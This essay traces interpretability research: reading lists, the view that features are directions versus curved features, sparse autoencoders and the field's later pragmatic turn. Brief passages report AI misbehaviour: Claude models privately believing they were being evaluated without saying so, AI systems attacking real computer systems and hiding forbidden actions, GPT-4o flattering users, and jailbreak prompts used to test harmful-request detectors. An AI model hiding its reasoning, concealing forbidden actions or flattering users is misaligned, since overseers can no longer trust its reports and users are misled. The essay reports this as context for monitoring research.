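The defence is stronger on curved features, where the change led to successful predictions and to experiments that the old definition discouraged. By Lakatos's standard that is modest progress. The general claim that features add and scale throughout a network has so far had no comparable success. The most helpful experiment would be to pick a curved feature in a large language model, define beforehand what counts as a stronger or weaker instance of each value, and check whether strength changes only the distance from the centre. If strength also changed the value, as it does in the onion, the condition that Olah called essential would have failed in the kind of model that the field most wants to understand.

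## What reading lists select and leave out

In 2024 a newcomer to interpretability could learn that features are directions without hearing about the circular representations of weekdays or Olah's reply to that finding. Whether they heard about these depended on the canon, the works recommended in reading lists, courses and introductions. The field has no standard textbook, so much of its canon comes from lists that individual researchers compile and annotate.

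Neel Nanda, who found that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly, wrote two of these lists. His October 2022 list sorts papers into four levels of priority. *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* replaced it in mid-2024. In most entries in both lists, Nanda summarizes the paper and gives his opinion of it, and in many he also advises readers which parts to study and which to skim or skip. Another part of the canon is ARENA, a free course in which participants write code to reproduce results from chosen papers. BlueDot's introductory course on AI safety lists ARENA's interpretability chapter as an optional resource in *Unit 4*.

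### An audit of the 2024 list

The counts in this section are this reference's own. They cover the 41 works that have their own entry in Nanda's 2024 list, leaving out tutorials and papers that appear only inside another work's entry. Each entry has a code for its year, for whether Nanda was an author, for the reading advice, and for how the work, as Nanda describes it, relates to the idea that features are directions:

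- **Assumes:** the work starts from directions in order to study something else, such as how to improve a sparse autoencoder.
- **Supports:** it offers evidence that particular features are directions, usually with a method that looks only for directions.
- **Tests:** it compares a linear explanation with a nonlinear one.
- **Conflicts:** it contains a result that is hard to reconcile with single directions, even if nobody presented it that way.
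- **No bearing:** it is about something else, such as which attention heads matter for a task.

| Relation to directions | Entries | Nanda an author | Read closely | Read part, skim or skip the rest | Skim or skip | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes | 13 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Supports | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Tests | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conflicts | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
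| No bearing | 17 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| All | 41 | 19 | 4 | 7 | 13 | 17 |

About half the entries assume or support the directions view, and only three conflict with it. One is the original Othello paper. Another is Gabriel Goh and colleagues' 2021 study of neurons in CLIP, a model that handles both images and text. Nanda comments that the study gives weak evidence that different ranges of a neuron's activity have different meanings, in which case the direction as a whole would have no single meaning. The third is Nanda's own *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), about a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. The network places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation, much as larger models seem to do with weekdays.

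Of the eleven entries on Nanda's list that support, test or conflict with the directions view, three (27%) conflict with it. The published evidence has a similar balance. In the table of evidence that Lee, Canby and colleagues compiled, five of 17 findings (29%) had shapes other than a single direction. The comparison is loose, because their table counts findings rather than papers and covers two more years of research. Still, it gives no sign that Nanda picked papers to protect the hypothesis.

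The reading advice looks more one-sided, since all four works that Nanda tells people to read closely assume or support directions. But this could easily be chance. Of the 24 entries with advice, four got the strongest recommendation. If Nanda had handed out those four at random, the three conflicting works would all have missed out 56% of the time:

(20/24) × (19/23) × (18/22) = 0.56

He also recommends skimming or skipping eight works that have nothing to do with directions, including several he admires.

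All these figures rest on judgement calls, and nobody has coded the list a second time to check them. It can be hard to tell whether a paper assumes directions or supports them, and a stricter coder might move the paper on modular addition to "no bearing", since it did not present its circles as a problem. The codes for reading advice are based on the wording of each entry, not on the bold type that Nanda used to mark the most important papers.

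The clearest omission is in how the entries describe the conflicting results. Nanda recommends engaging deeply with the method for modular addition, which he calls weird and unexpected but also natural for a system built on linear algebra. He does not mention that it involves a two-dimensional feature. A reader could follow all his advice and study a network that stores numbers on circles without learning that circles raise a question about treating features as directions.

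### Recent work before first discoveries

Nanda explains how he chose the papers in his 2024 list. He was writing for people with limited time who wanted to catch up as fast as possible. He says he deliberately did not always cite the first paper to introduce an idea, is "massively biased towards recent work", and recommends a lot of his own work.

The counts support him. Thirty of the 41 works date from 2023 or 2024, and none is older than 2020. The rule alone excludes the word analogies of 2013, Hinton's distributed representations and the 1996 work on sparse coding. Nanda was an author of 19 of the works. He makes this clear in his entries for 16, but readers could easily miss the other three without checking the author lists, as he had warned might happen.

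The share of Nanda's own work on his reading lists grew quickly. He was an author of four of the 21 papers on the 2022 list, counting the two papers on curve detectors as one entry and the rest of their series as another. By 2024 he had supervised many projects through MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and about a quarter of the works on the newer list came from those projects. Someone who learns from that list therefore learns a good deal of one group's taste. But a mentor knows the strengths and weaknesses of the group's own papers unusually well, so Nanda's comments on those papers are likely to be his most useful.

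Nanda kept only ten of the 21 papers from his 2022 list in the 2024 version. In 2022 he had told readers to engage with all of *Zoom In* and had called the work on curve detectors a gold standard. He dropped both, along with a paper on the geometry of BERT, an early language model. These were among the entries most relevant to features with more than one dimension, since the angle of a curve varies continuously around a circle. But the field had moved to language models, and Nanda dropped nearly all the papers on image recognisers, so the change needs no special explanation.

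Cutting *Zoom In* also removed Nanda's 2022 warning that the paper's claims were "definitely not obviously true" and his suggestion to think about what the world would look like if they were false. He had described the claims as a starting point, not something the field had to believe. The 2024 list has no similar exercise for the linear representation hypothesis. It introduces superposition with the statement that "we believe" a model has a huge dictionary of features, each with its own vector, and that activations are sparse combinations of these vectors.

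That introduction supports Lewis Smith's recollection that the strong view was widespread in 2024. Smith thought people rarely spelled it out, but it appears in this guide for beginners in nearly the form he criticised. The wording leaves room for doubt, because Nanda wrote "we believe", which reports a shared opinion, and did not say that the dictionary accounts for everything in a model.

### What readers can skip

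Both of Nanda's lists give almost the same advice about *Toy Models of Superposition*. Readers should study the main intuitions, the strategic discussion and the first two sections closely, and can skim the rest. The rest includes the triangles, pentagons and other shapes that features form, which Nanda finds very cool but "a bit of a nerd snipe" (a tempting distraction). He adds that these results do not obviously generalise to real models.

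This was good advice about those shapes. Later theory suggests that some of them are specific to the toy network. They also concern how separate directions are arranged, whereas a circle of weekdays is a single feature. The risk is that readers conclude that geometry in general is optional. The list gives them little reason to think otherwise, because it contains no paper on how a feature's values are arranged in a language model.

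Nanda expresses the preference for single directions more directly in a comment on distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. The method uses training to find a subspace where swapping activations between two inputs changes the output as predicted. The subspace can have many dimensions, but Nanda thinks one is often enough and remarks that the paper does not focus on keeping the subspaces small. Preferring small subspaces is reasonable, since a search with more dimensions has more freedom to find something that works by accident. But a circular feature needs two dimensions, so a researcher who insists on one will miss the other.

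The Othello entries are fairly even-handed. Nanda tells readers that, given his summary, the original paper is not worth reading closely except as an exercise, and he describes his own reply as "not obviously worth reading" for the same reason. He also includes the original paper's anomaly in his summary: linear probes failed and nonlinear ones succeeded, which made the board representation appear nonlinear.

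However, Nanda points readers to a later post in his series for a detailed account of how he made his research decisions. Readers looking for an example of good taste will therefore see a researcher doubt a nonlinear result, look for a better description and find a linear one. It is an excellent example, but the list has no matching account of a researcher who looked for a direction and found that describing the feature required a curve.

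Nanda also applies the newer theory to older work. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same neuron in BERT seemed to represent different things depending on which dataset they searched for the examples that activated it most. Nanda says this makes sense given *Toy Models of Superposition*, because features are directions that probably don't line up with neurons, and each dataset brings out different features. He may well be right, but his reading turns a warning about how easily researchers misread a network into a result that the current theory explains, much as the textbooks Kuhn describes turn earlier findings into contributions to the present view.

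### The missing paper on weekday circles

Engels and colleagues released the first version of *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* in May 2024. Nanda's 2024 list does not include it.

Lack of time does not fully explain this, because the list includes several other papers from May and June 2024, including *Scaling Monosemanticity* and OpenAI's work on larger sparse autoencoders. Still, a list of favourites leaves out nearly every paper published in a given month, and the recent papers on this one mostly came from Nanda's collaborators or from the largest AI companies, whose work was hard to miss. Most of the other evidence for curved features, such as the onion representation, the number helix and the study of line breaks in Claude, came later.

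The omission alone is weak evidence of bias. It matters more that nobody added the paper afterwards. About eighteen months later, Nanda reviewed the list and wrote that it "direly needs an update", because the field had progressed and his views had changed. He had been too busy to update it. He also thought that a year of use was enough to justify the work, which took an estimated five to ten hours.

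By September 2025, his advice to newcomers had also changed. He told them to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn through small research projects. He warned that they often end up working on old fads, such as small networks trained on arithmetic (like the one that places numbers on circles) and minor improvements to sparse autoencoders. He still recommended the 2024 list, but told people to skim the summaries and choose a few papers to explore further.

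By then, Nanda was using the weekday circle in his teaching as an example of a hypothesis that a beginner might form and then test, alongside the idea that a single direction controls refusal. He treated the two as equally ordinary findings. But the first projects he suggested included reproducing the refusal direction and the linear probes for truth, and none involved a curved feature. He also warned that beginners often waste time on one random anomaly. That is sensible advice for someone with a week to spend, although it makes beginners unlikely to pursue an anomaly that turns out to matter.

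### Warnings inside the canon

The 2024 list has a section called "Paper Back-and-Forths", which covers exciting papers with subtle flaws that later work exposed. This section is the strongest evidence that the list is not a simple success story. Nanda writes that researchers can very easily believe an elegant hypothesis that is partly or completely wrong, and that reading such cases trains them to attack their own results.

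Nanda's main example is ROME, a 2022 method by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues for editing facts in a language model. They changed the model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave consistent answers to related questions. Nanda asks readers to find the flaw and hides his answer in a simple cipher so they can try first. The flaw is that the method added a fact without removing the old one. It only had to boost "Rome" enough whenever the tower came up, so mentioning the tower and then asking where Barack Obama was born could also produce "Rome". The method's success also did not show where the model had stored the original fact. Peter Hase and colleagues later found no correlation between how easily a fact could be edited at a layer and how much that layer mattered when researchers swapped activations.

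Some of the warnings concern directions themselves. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda showed that a direction can pass a causal test even if the model doesn't use it to represent the feature in question. A layer with two coordinates is enough to show how:

- The first coordinate pushes the output towards plural verbs, but it is 0 for every real input.
- The second is −1 for singular words and 1 for plural words, but no later layer reads it.

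The representation of plurality that the network does use is somewhere else. A researcher who searches for a direction that both tracks plurality and changes the output may settle on (1, 1). To test it, the researcher takes a singular word at (0, −1) and replaces the part of its activation along (1, 1) with the same part from a plural word at (0, 1):

(0, −1) − (−0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0)

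The first coordinate is now 1, so the model switches to a plural verb. The test appears to have succeeded, although the model uses neither coordinate when it normally handles plurals. Makelov and colleagues found that pairs of directions that can produce this misleading result exist throughout real models. Anyone who understands this finding will be slower to accept a successful edit as proof that a feature is a direction.

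Nanda also writes frankly about failures he was part of. He co-wrote a 2022 paper on a new type of neuron that seemed to solve superposition, until the team realised it had only hidden the problem elsewhere in the network. He recommends the paper mainly for the lesson that illusions are everywhere in the field. He calls sparse autoencoders one of the field's most promising tools, but he expects views of them to change substantially within a year or two and asks for proof that they beat simpler methods on real tasks. He also notes that the version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge did not show that sparse autoencoders are the best way to steer a model.

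Readers of the list learn a great deal of scepticism, mostly about whether a particular method found what its users thought it found. The list includes much less on whether features have to be directions. Someone trained on it would probably check carefully that a reported direction was real, but might not ask whether a search had failed because the feature had another shape.

### ARENA and other reading lists

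Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) lists twelve sets of exercises in ARENA's interpretability chapter as of August 2026. Under the same coding rules, five assume or support the idea that features are directions: one on linear probes, one on steering, two on sparse autoencoders and one on superposition. Another set covers Othello-GPT, and one covers modular arithmetic, where the model represents numbers on circles. The remaining five cover other topics, such as building a language model from scratch. No set is mainly about curved features in language models.

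The way ARENA chooses its material may contribute to this. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes starting with something concrete, such as a published paper, replicating it, and turning the code into exercises. This favours results with a clear procedure that students can complete in a day or two. But it doesn't rule out circular features, because Engels and colleagues found theirs in GPT-2, which is small enough for students to run.

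ARENA's treatment of superposition resembles Nanda's. In *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders colab*, Callum McDougall offers a long version of the exercises and a shorter one that he recommends to most people. The shorter version omits the geometry of features, which he calls "non-crucial". The agreement isn't independent, because McDougall discussed the exercises with Nanda before releasing them publicly, and Nanda refers readers of his list to ARENA to learn about sparse autoencoders.

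Later additions to the course give students practice at being sceptical. *New ARENA material*, a 2026 announcement of eight more exercise sets, describes an exercise in which steering fails and students explain why. In others, students work out whether a model's apparent misbehaviour has a harmless cause. The new sets also add work on directions, including a replication of the truth probes and a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from more fantastical ones.

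For comparison, Kola Ayonrinde (koayon) compiled a list for philosophers, *Philosophy of Interpretability Papers*. It has 28 distinct works, from Kuhn's *Structure* to Sharkey's history of waves and crises, and Ayonrinde was an author of four. The entry on Kuhn gives features that are "non-linearly represented" as an example of an anomaly that could throw the field into crisis, yet none of the 28 works is a study of such features. The section on representations has three entries, two of them about sparse autoencoders. Ayonrinde knew that the anomaly mattered and was choosing papers for philosophers, so a deliberate effort to protect the directions view would not explain the omission very well. Perhaps there was not yet a paper on such features that everyone felt obliged to read.

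University courses show that other selections are possible. At Northeastern University, one course's supplementary readings include a 2025 paper by Yocum, Olshausen and Weiss, which extends linear representations from single numbers to quantities that vary over a space, such as positions or directions. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) opened a class on the subject by asking whether single neurons stand for concepts, and brought in Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland from the older connectionist tradition, so students learned that the idea of representations spread over many neurons has a long history.

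A course with another goal can also emphasize different readings. MAIA, a student group at MIT, has a unit that asks students for the strongest cases for and against using interpretability to detect deceptive AI. Its recommended readings include an essay arguing against most theories of how interpretability could help with safety. *Toy Models of Superposition* is an optional reading.

### Where papers say the idea came from

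Research papers also pass on a history through the works they credit. The papers discussed so far do not agree on where the directions idea began. In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg traced the linear representation hypothesis to the word vectors of 2013. A year later, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* credited it to two works, one of them *Toy Models of Superposition*. Gurnee and colleagues' study of line breaks refers readers to Olah's 2024 note for what "linear" and "multidimensional" mean. Each citation suits its paper. Word analogies are a good precedent for flipping a disc by adding a vector, and a paper about circular features needs the definition that those features appear to violate.

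Engels and colleagues were challenging the idea that every feature has one dimension, but their summary of earlier work mostly follows the progress account, moving from the hypothesis to a theoretical argument for it and then to the success of sparse autoencoders. They also write that there had been "comparatively little research on nonlinear features" ("multi-dimensional" in a later version). If such research was scarce in 2024, a fair reading list from that year would have contained little of it.

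By July 2026 a major paper could start from the directions idea. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says early on that a model's internal states consist of vectors for specific concepts. Its examples range from the Golden Gate Bridge to the number of characters in a line of text, which Gurnee and colleagues had found represented along a twisting curve. The list does not mention that the representation of the character count has a different shape from that of the bridge. This omission does little harm there because the paper is about something else.

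The paper's method, the Jacobian lens, assigns one direction to each token in the model's vocabulary. For a given layer, the researchers measure how a small change to the activation would affect the model's final layer, average this over a thousand texts, and use the result to find the direction that makes the model more likely to produce each token, now or later. The lens picked up signs that a model suspected it was being tested, and when the researchers suppressed what it found, complex reasoning suffered more than fluent speech. But like a sparse autoencoder, the lens can only return directions, so these results are little evidence for the strong form of the hypothesis.

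The same paper is more careful in its mathematics, where it describes activations as sums of sparse linear features "if we view" them that way. A specialist will notice the condition, but a student who first learned the idea as a fact about language models may not go back and reclassify it as an assumption.

### For and against short lists

Nanda defends selective lists on practical grounds in his later review. He thinks surveys of all the papers are often unhelpful, because many papers are not worth reading. Experienced researchers can write opinionated guides fairly quickly, but seldom do because they are busy. Without such a guide, a beginner has to judge hundreds of papers before knowing enough to judge them. Shared reading also gives people common examples, so a mentor can mention the Othello result and expect a student to know what went wrong. This argument is close to Kuhn's defence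 of textbooks.

An opinionated list also has an advantage over one that looks neutral, because readers know whose taste it reflects. In the 2022 list, Nanda admitted that he rarely found the wider academic field of interpretability useful in his work. He still recommended a survey of the field, partly so that readers could check whether he was being overconfident or arrogant.

Critics can reply that disclosing a bias doesn't remove its effect. Readers who know that Nanda prefers recent work and likes directions still won't learn from this about Smolensky, or that someone has found a circular representation. First impressions may also last, since beginners use the first framework they learn to interpret whatever they read next. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on people who learned interpretability from different lists.

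Readers may also rely on summaries instead of reading the papers. Nanda suggests that reading his annotations may be about as good as skimming the papers. That is probably true for learning what a paper found, but less so for learning what it left open, because an annotation of two or three sentences has little room for caveats. Bricken and colleagues, for example, took no position on whether networks are really made of features. Nanda does raise an important caveat in his entry on their paper, that linear features are unsurprising in a one-layer model, but he then reassures readers that later work supports the results.

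Lists can also lag behind their authors' views. Nanda's opinion of sparse autoencoders fell well before he found time to revise the entries that praise them, and people kept using the list in the meantime. Having several lists would help if their compilers chose independently. But Nanda recommends ARENA, ARENA's author consulted Nanda, and BlueDot recommends ARENA, so a newcomer who follows all three may still get much the same selection.

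Limited time is a good reason to leave out most papers, including some important ones, but it does not explain why a list would include a network that stores numbers on circles without mentioning what the circles imply. One more sentence in that entry, with a pointer to Engels and colleagues, would have taken readers a few seconds to read.

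## Whether the histories changed what researchers worked on

After 2022, interpretability researchers very quickly changed what they wrote about. Histories of steady progress may have caused some of that change, but good results, free software and hiring could have produced much the same pattern without them.

### Papers that name the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues counted the papers on Google Scholar that use the term "linear representation hypothesis" and found two from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. They also sorted 67 works from this literature by what each does with the hypothesis, listing a few of them twice.

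| Use of the hypothesis | Works |
|---|---|
| Justifies a method, such as a linear probe or sparse autoencoder | 38 |
| Offers examples that support it | 11 |
| Discusses its limits | 7 |
| Reports counterexamples | 6 |
| Derives other theory from it | 5 |
| Gives theoretical arguments for it | 4 |
| Tests it statistically | 2 |
| Studies when it holds | 1 |

More than six times as many works use the hypothesis to justify a method as report a counterexample. We would expect roughly this if newcomers had learned to take directions for granted. Lee and colleagues worry that the hypothesis has become a slogan. Authors cite evidence about one layer or feature to justify using a linear tool on another, which makes the choice look better supported than it is.

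But the ratio is not very surprising. Similarly, few chemists who use a thermometer test whether mercury expands evenly. Some of the 38 works also expose flaws in linear methods. Tan and colleagues found steering unreliable, and Makelov and colleagues described directions that pass causal tests misleadingly. Two research groups have papers on both sides of the table. Engels and colleagues reported the weekday circles, and Lei and Cooper reported the spiral for the periodic table, but each group also wrote a paper that relies on the hypothesis to justify its methods.

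The yearly totals are hard to interpret because they track the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used a linear probe to recover the structure of sentences. They chose a linear probe so that it could not learn grammar by itself, and they did not appeal to any hypothesis about networks. Lee and colleagues leave such work out of their survey. If someone did the same study today and added the now fashionable phrase, the count would go up with no change in what people study. A well-known 2024 paper by Kiho Park and colleagues also has the phrase in its title, so a full-text search may pick up papers that only cite it.

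The totals also do not show how fast interpretability as a whole was growing, or how many papers studied curved features without mentioning the hypothesis. All six works with counterexamples date from 2024 or 2025, so interest in the exceptions was growing too.

### The enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations with a dictionary of directions, make a better test case because researchers chose them over other tools and later had good reasons to give them up.

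After Bricken and colleagues and Huben and colleagues published their results in 2023, other teams quickly took up sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in a 2024 progress update that its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on the autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes them as the "hot topic" of the field for a year and a half. It adds that relatively few studies had rigorously compared how useful they were against standard methods. Most had instead measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations, or how well the model still predicted text using the rebuilt activations.

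These measures could make serious damage to a model look small. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) reported that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a model usually made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many people outside the field did not realise this. Bushnaq suspected this was partly because papers reported the damage on a linear scale, where an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0. The first increase is much worse, because models need far more computation to improve once they are already good.

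Nanda replied that this seemed true, but guessed that the dictionaries could still be useful. So specialists knew about the weakness. They may have kept going because they believed a good story, or they may have been betting on a young method, which was reasonable only if someone eventually checked whether the method worked.

### Google DeepMind's test

Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a check in March 2025. Smith, the first author, had questioned the strong view of features the year before. The team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were ever going to make models understandable, they should already help with some task people cared about for other reasons.

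The task was to recognise prompts from users who want help with something harmful. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful sentence in capital letters. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used unfamiliar jailbreaks.

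The researchers compared an ordinary linear probe with probes that could use only a few dictionary entries. They expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar prompts, since it learns directly from labelled examples. They thought the dictionary probes might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful entries should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

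Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Probe on one dictionary entry | Failed to fit the training data | Below the linear probe |
| Probe on about 20 entries | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
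| Linear probe on the rebuilt activations | Within 0.002 of the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

The last row suggests the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information. A score of about 0.95 means the detector ranks roughly one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 for the linear probe on the original activations. Giving the dictionaries extra training on conversations closed only about half the gap between the dictionary probes and the linear probe.

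The dictionaries did help in one way that the scores don't reflect. While inspecting the entries that best separated the two groups of prompts, the researchers found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this difference and others before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from data that the autoencoder had helped them correct.

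The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but to keep using them as a tool, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They wrote that their own result was disheartening, but that it would not have been enough to change their priorities without the negative results other groups were reporting at about the same time.

The winning method, a linear probe, also relies on a direction, so the result left Smith and colleagues less confident in dictionaries and more impressed by linear probes, which they said took little compute and worked surprisingly well. They suggested several reasons for the dictionaries' failure, including that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or that the dictionaries might have missed or blurred the concepts that mattered. They did not suggest that the concept might be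 curved, and the linear probe's nearly perfect score gave them little reason to. However, Gurnee and colleagues later found that a linear probe could read a character count very well even though Claude stored the count along a twisting curve.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was one of the parallel studies. Engels had led the work on weekday circles, and Nanda was also in the group. Across 113 classification tasks, probes built on dictionary entries seldom beat ordinary ones. The dictionary probes' main advantage came when many training labels were wrong. The dictionaries also seemed good at exposing poor datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues then got similar results with simple methods that did not use dictionaries.

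*AxBench* (2025) tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts. For steering, the researchers tried each method at 14 strengths, picked the best strength using half of a set of instructions, and judged the results on the other half. They took the concepts from the published labels of an existing autoencoder, so the autoencoder's dictionary was supposed to have an entry for each one. The dictionary still lost to several simpler methods, and at steering it lost both to fine-tuning the model and to just asking for the concept in the prompt. Some of the labels may have described their entries badly, which would have hurt the dictionary, but anyone who uses a dictionary depends on such labels.

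*Position* (2025) accepts these results but argues that the tasks favored the competing methods, because the researcher already knows which concept to look for in each one. An autoencoder learns its concepts during training, so it should be better suited to finding ones that nobody thought of, like the question marks in DeepMind's data. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes even the steering result, and reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The case against sparse autoencoders looked stronger in 2025 than it does now, but many researchers had already changed direction by then.

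### Hendrycks and Hiscott

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott drew a much broader conclusion in AI Frontiers. They wrote that Google DeepMind had lowered the priority of mechanistic interpretability, although its team had announced this only for research on sparse autoencoders. In their view, the autoencoders were the latest in a series of methods that caused excitement and then failed to hold up. Another example was a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model. Researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task, and these parts explained the model's behaviour less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

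Their general argument is that compressing a model into an explanation short enough for a person to follow has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a paragraph. This is a good argument against hoping for a complete explanation, but it has less force against partial ones, such as a probe that detects harmful requests.

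Hendrycks and Hiscott also explain why the research continued. They think it attracts people with "neat aesthetic tastes", who want a machine they can take apart, and they suggest that the attention it gets depends too much on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. On this account, taste and money came before the history of progress, which only made the work look justified. They give no evidence about anyone's motives, so this is still a hypothesis, but it is a serious alternative to the idea that the history shaped the taste.

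Two of the field's harshest critics, who reject the progress account, recommend representation engineering as an alternative. This method reads and changes concepts through patterns of activity across many neurons, and it mostly works with directions. A reader commented that it, too, assumes that networks encode concepts linearly. Since these critics favour it without accepting the history, belief in the history can't be the only reason people use such methods.

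Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers sceptics in general without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed and deterministic, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. Interpretability has also led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve an alternative to the transformer.

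Potts's biggest concession is about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. Potts encourages discouraged colleagues with a list of fields that once seemed irrelevant, including neural networks themselves and number theory before modern encryption, but every example is a success, as is the microscope in *Zoom In*.

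### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced a wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team was pivoting from ambitious reverse engineering to work that directly addresses problems in making advanced AI go well, with experiments to show whether it is helping. Nanda and Engels co-wrote the paper, as did Callum McDougall, who wrote ARENA's exercises on superposition. The people who had taught newcomers about sparse autoencoders were therefore among the first to move away from them. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's research into whether a Claude model realised it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

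Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. For years, its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey first gives practical reasons for the shift. New models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read the text may miss something important. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

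Neither team stopped looking inside models, and many of the newer tools are still linear. The Jacobian lens, which gives each token a direction, now has an improved version, the J++ lens. According to Anthropic's October 2026 updates, the new version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate linear map to each, and then merges the maps into one for the whole layer, mostly to discard clusters that give poor results. Keeping the maps separate could have allowed for curved representations, because a curve can be nearly straight within each cluster. Research on dictionaries has also continued. In its June 2026 updates, Anthropic calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and describes a new variety.

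Natural language autoencoders are a bigger departure because they don't require a concept to have its own direction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. A description could in principle give a position on a curve, such as "late on Monday", as easily as it could name a bridge.

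Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so they confirmed these findings with other methods. The method came from Anthropic, the company most closely associated with dictionaries. Anthropic's researchers would have been unlikely to build it if the history had confined them to linear methods.

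### Back to neurons

Some researchers now doubt an earlier step in the account of progress. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the team misread its famous example of superposition, the car feature spread over dog neurons. Cammarata says no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that could serve as an example.

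Cammarata attributes the messy neurons in InceptionV1 to a more ordinary cause, design flaws that overloaded the later layers. Newer design features, with no change in size or training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99% to 100%. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model, about 90% of the cases examined had one main function, but that figure depends heavily on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single function.

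*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives this some support. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons, picked with no additional training, could steer models about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but they beat a keyword search.

If Cammarata is right, researchers gave up on neurons partly because they misread one circuit, then spent years building dictionaries to untangle networks that were mostly not tangled. That would be the clearest case of a history redirecting the field. But researchers also had other evidence. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do use superposition, and a human rater in the study by Bricken and colleagues could form no hypothesis about the median neuron in their one-layer model. Better tools might have changed that rating,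 but in 2023 it was a good reason to try something else.

A return to neurons would also do little for curved features, because each neuron is still a single direction.

### What could explain the surge and the retreat

Good early results explain much of the surge in work on sparse autoencoders. The features were far easier to interpret than neurons were at the time, and the dictionaries worked on a commercial model. This explanation also predicts that researchers would retreat once the results became disappointing. A leading team did change its priorities about a year and a half after the first major papers, which is quick for a research programme that had taken so much effort. If histories of steady progress had strongly influenced researchers' judgement, they would probably have spent longer explaining the failures away.

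Free tools probably had a large effect on which models people studied. Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, and several of the comparisons used it. AxBench used the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights because it was the largest one whose autoencoders came with public concept labels, a practical reason that didn't depend on any belief about the nature of features. Autoencoders existed for a model three times that size, but their labels weren't public.

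Low compute requirements explain the popularity of probes and steering better than that of dictionaries, which take a lot of compute to train. They also explain why researchers who lost faith in dictionaries mostly turned to other linear methods.

Hiring matters because the field is small. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering models, so a decision by one large team can change the overall mix of research. Interest from other companies could do the same. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, where Cammarata is now based, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

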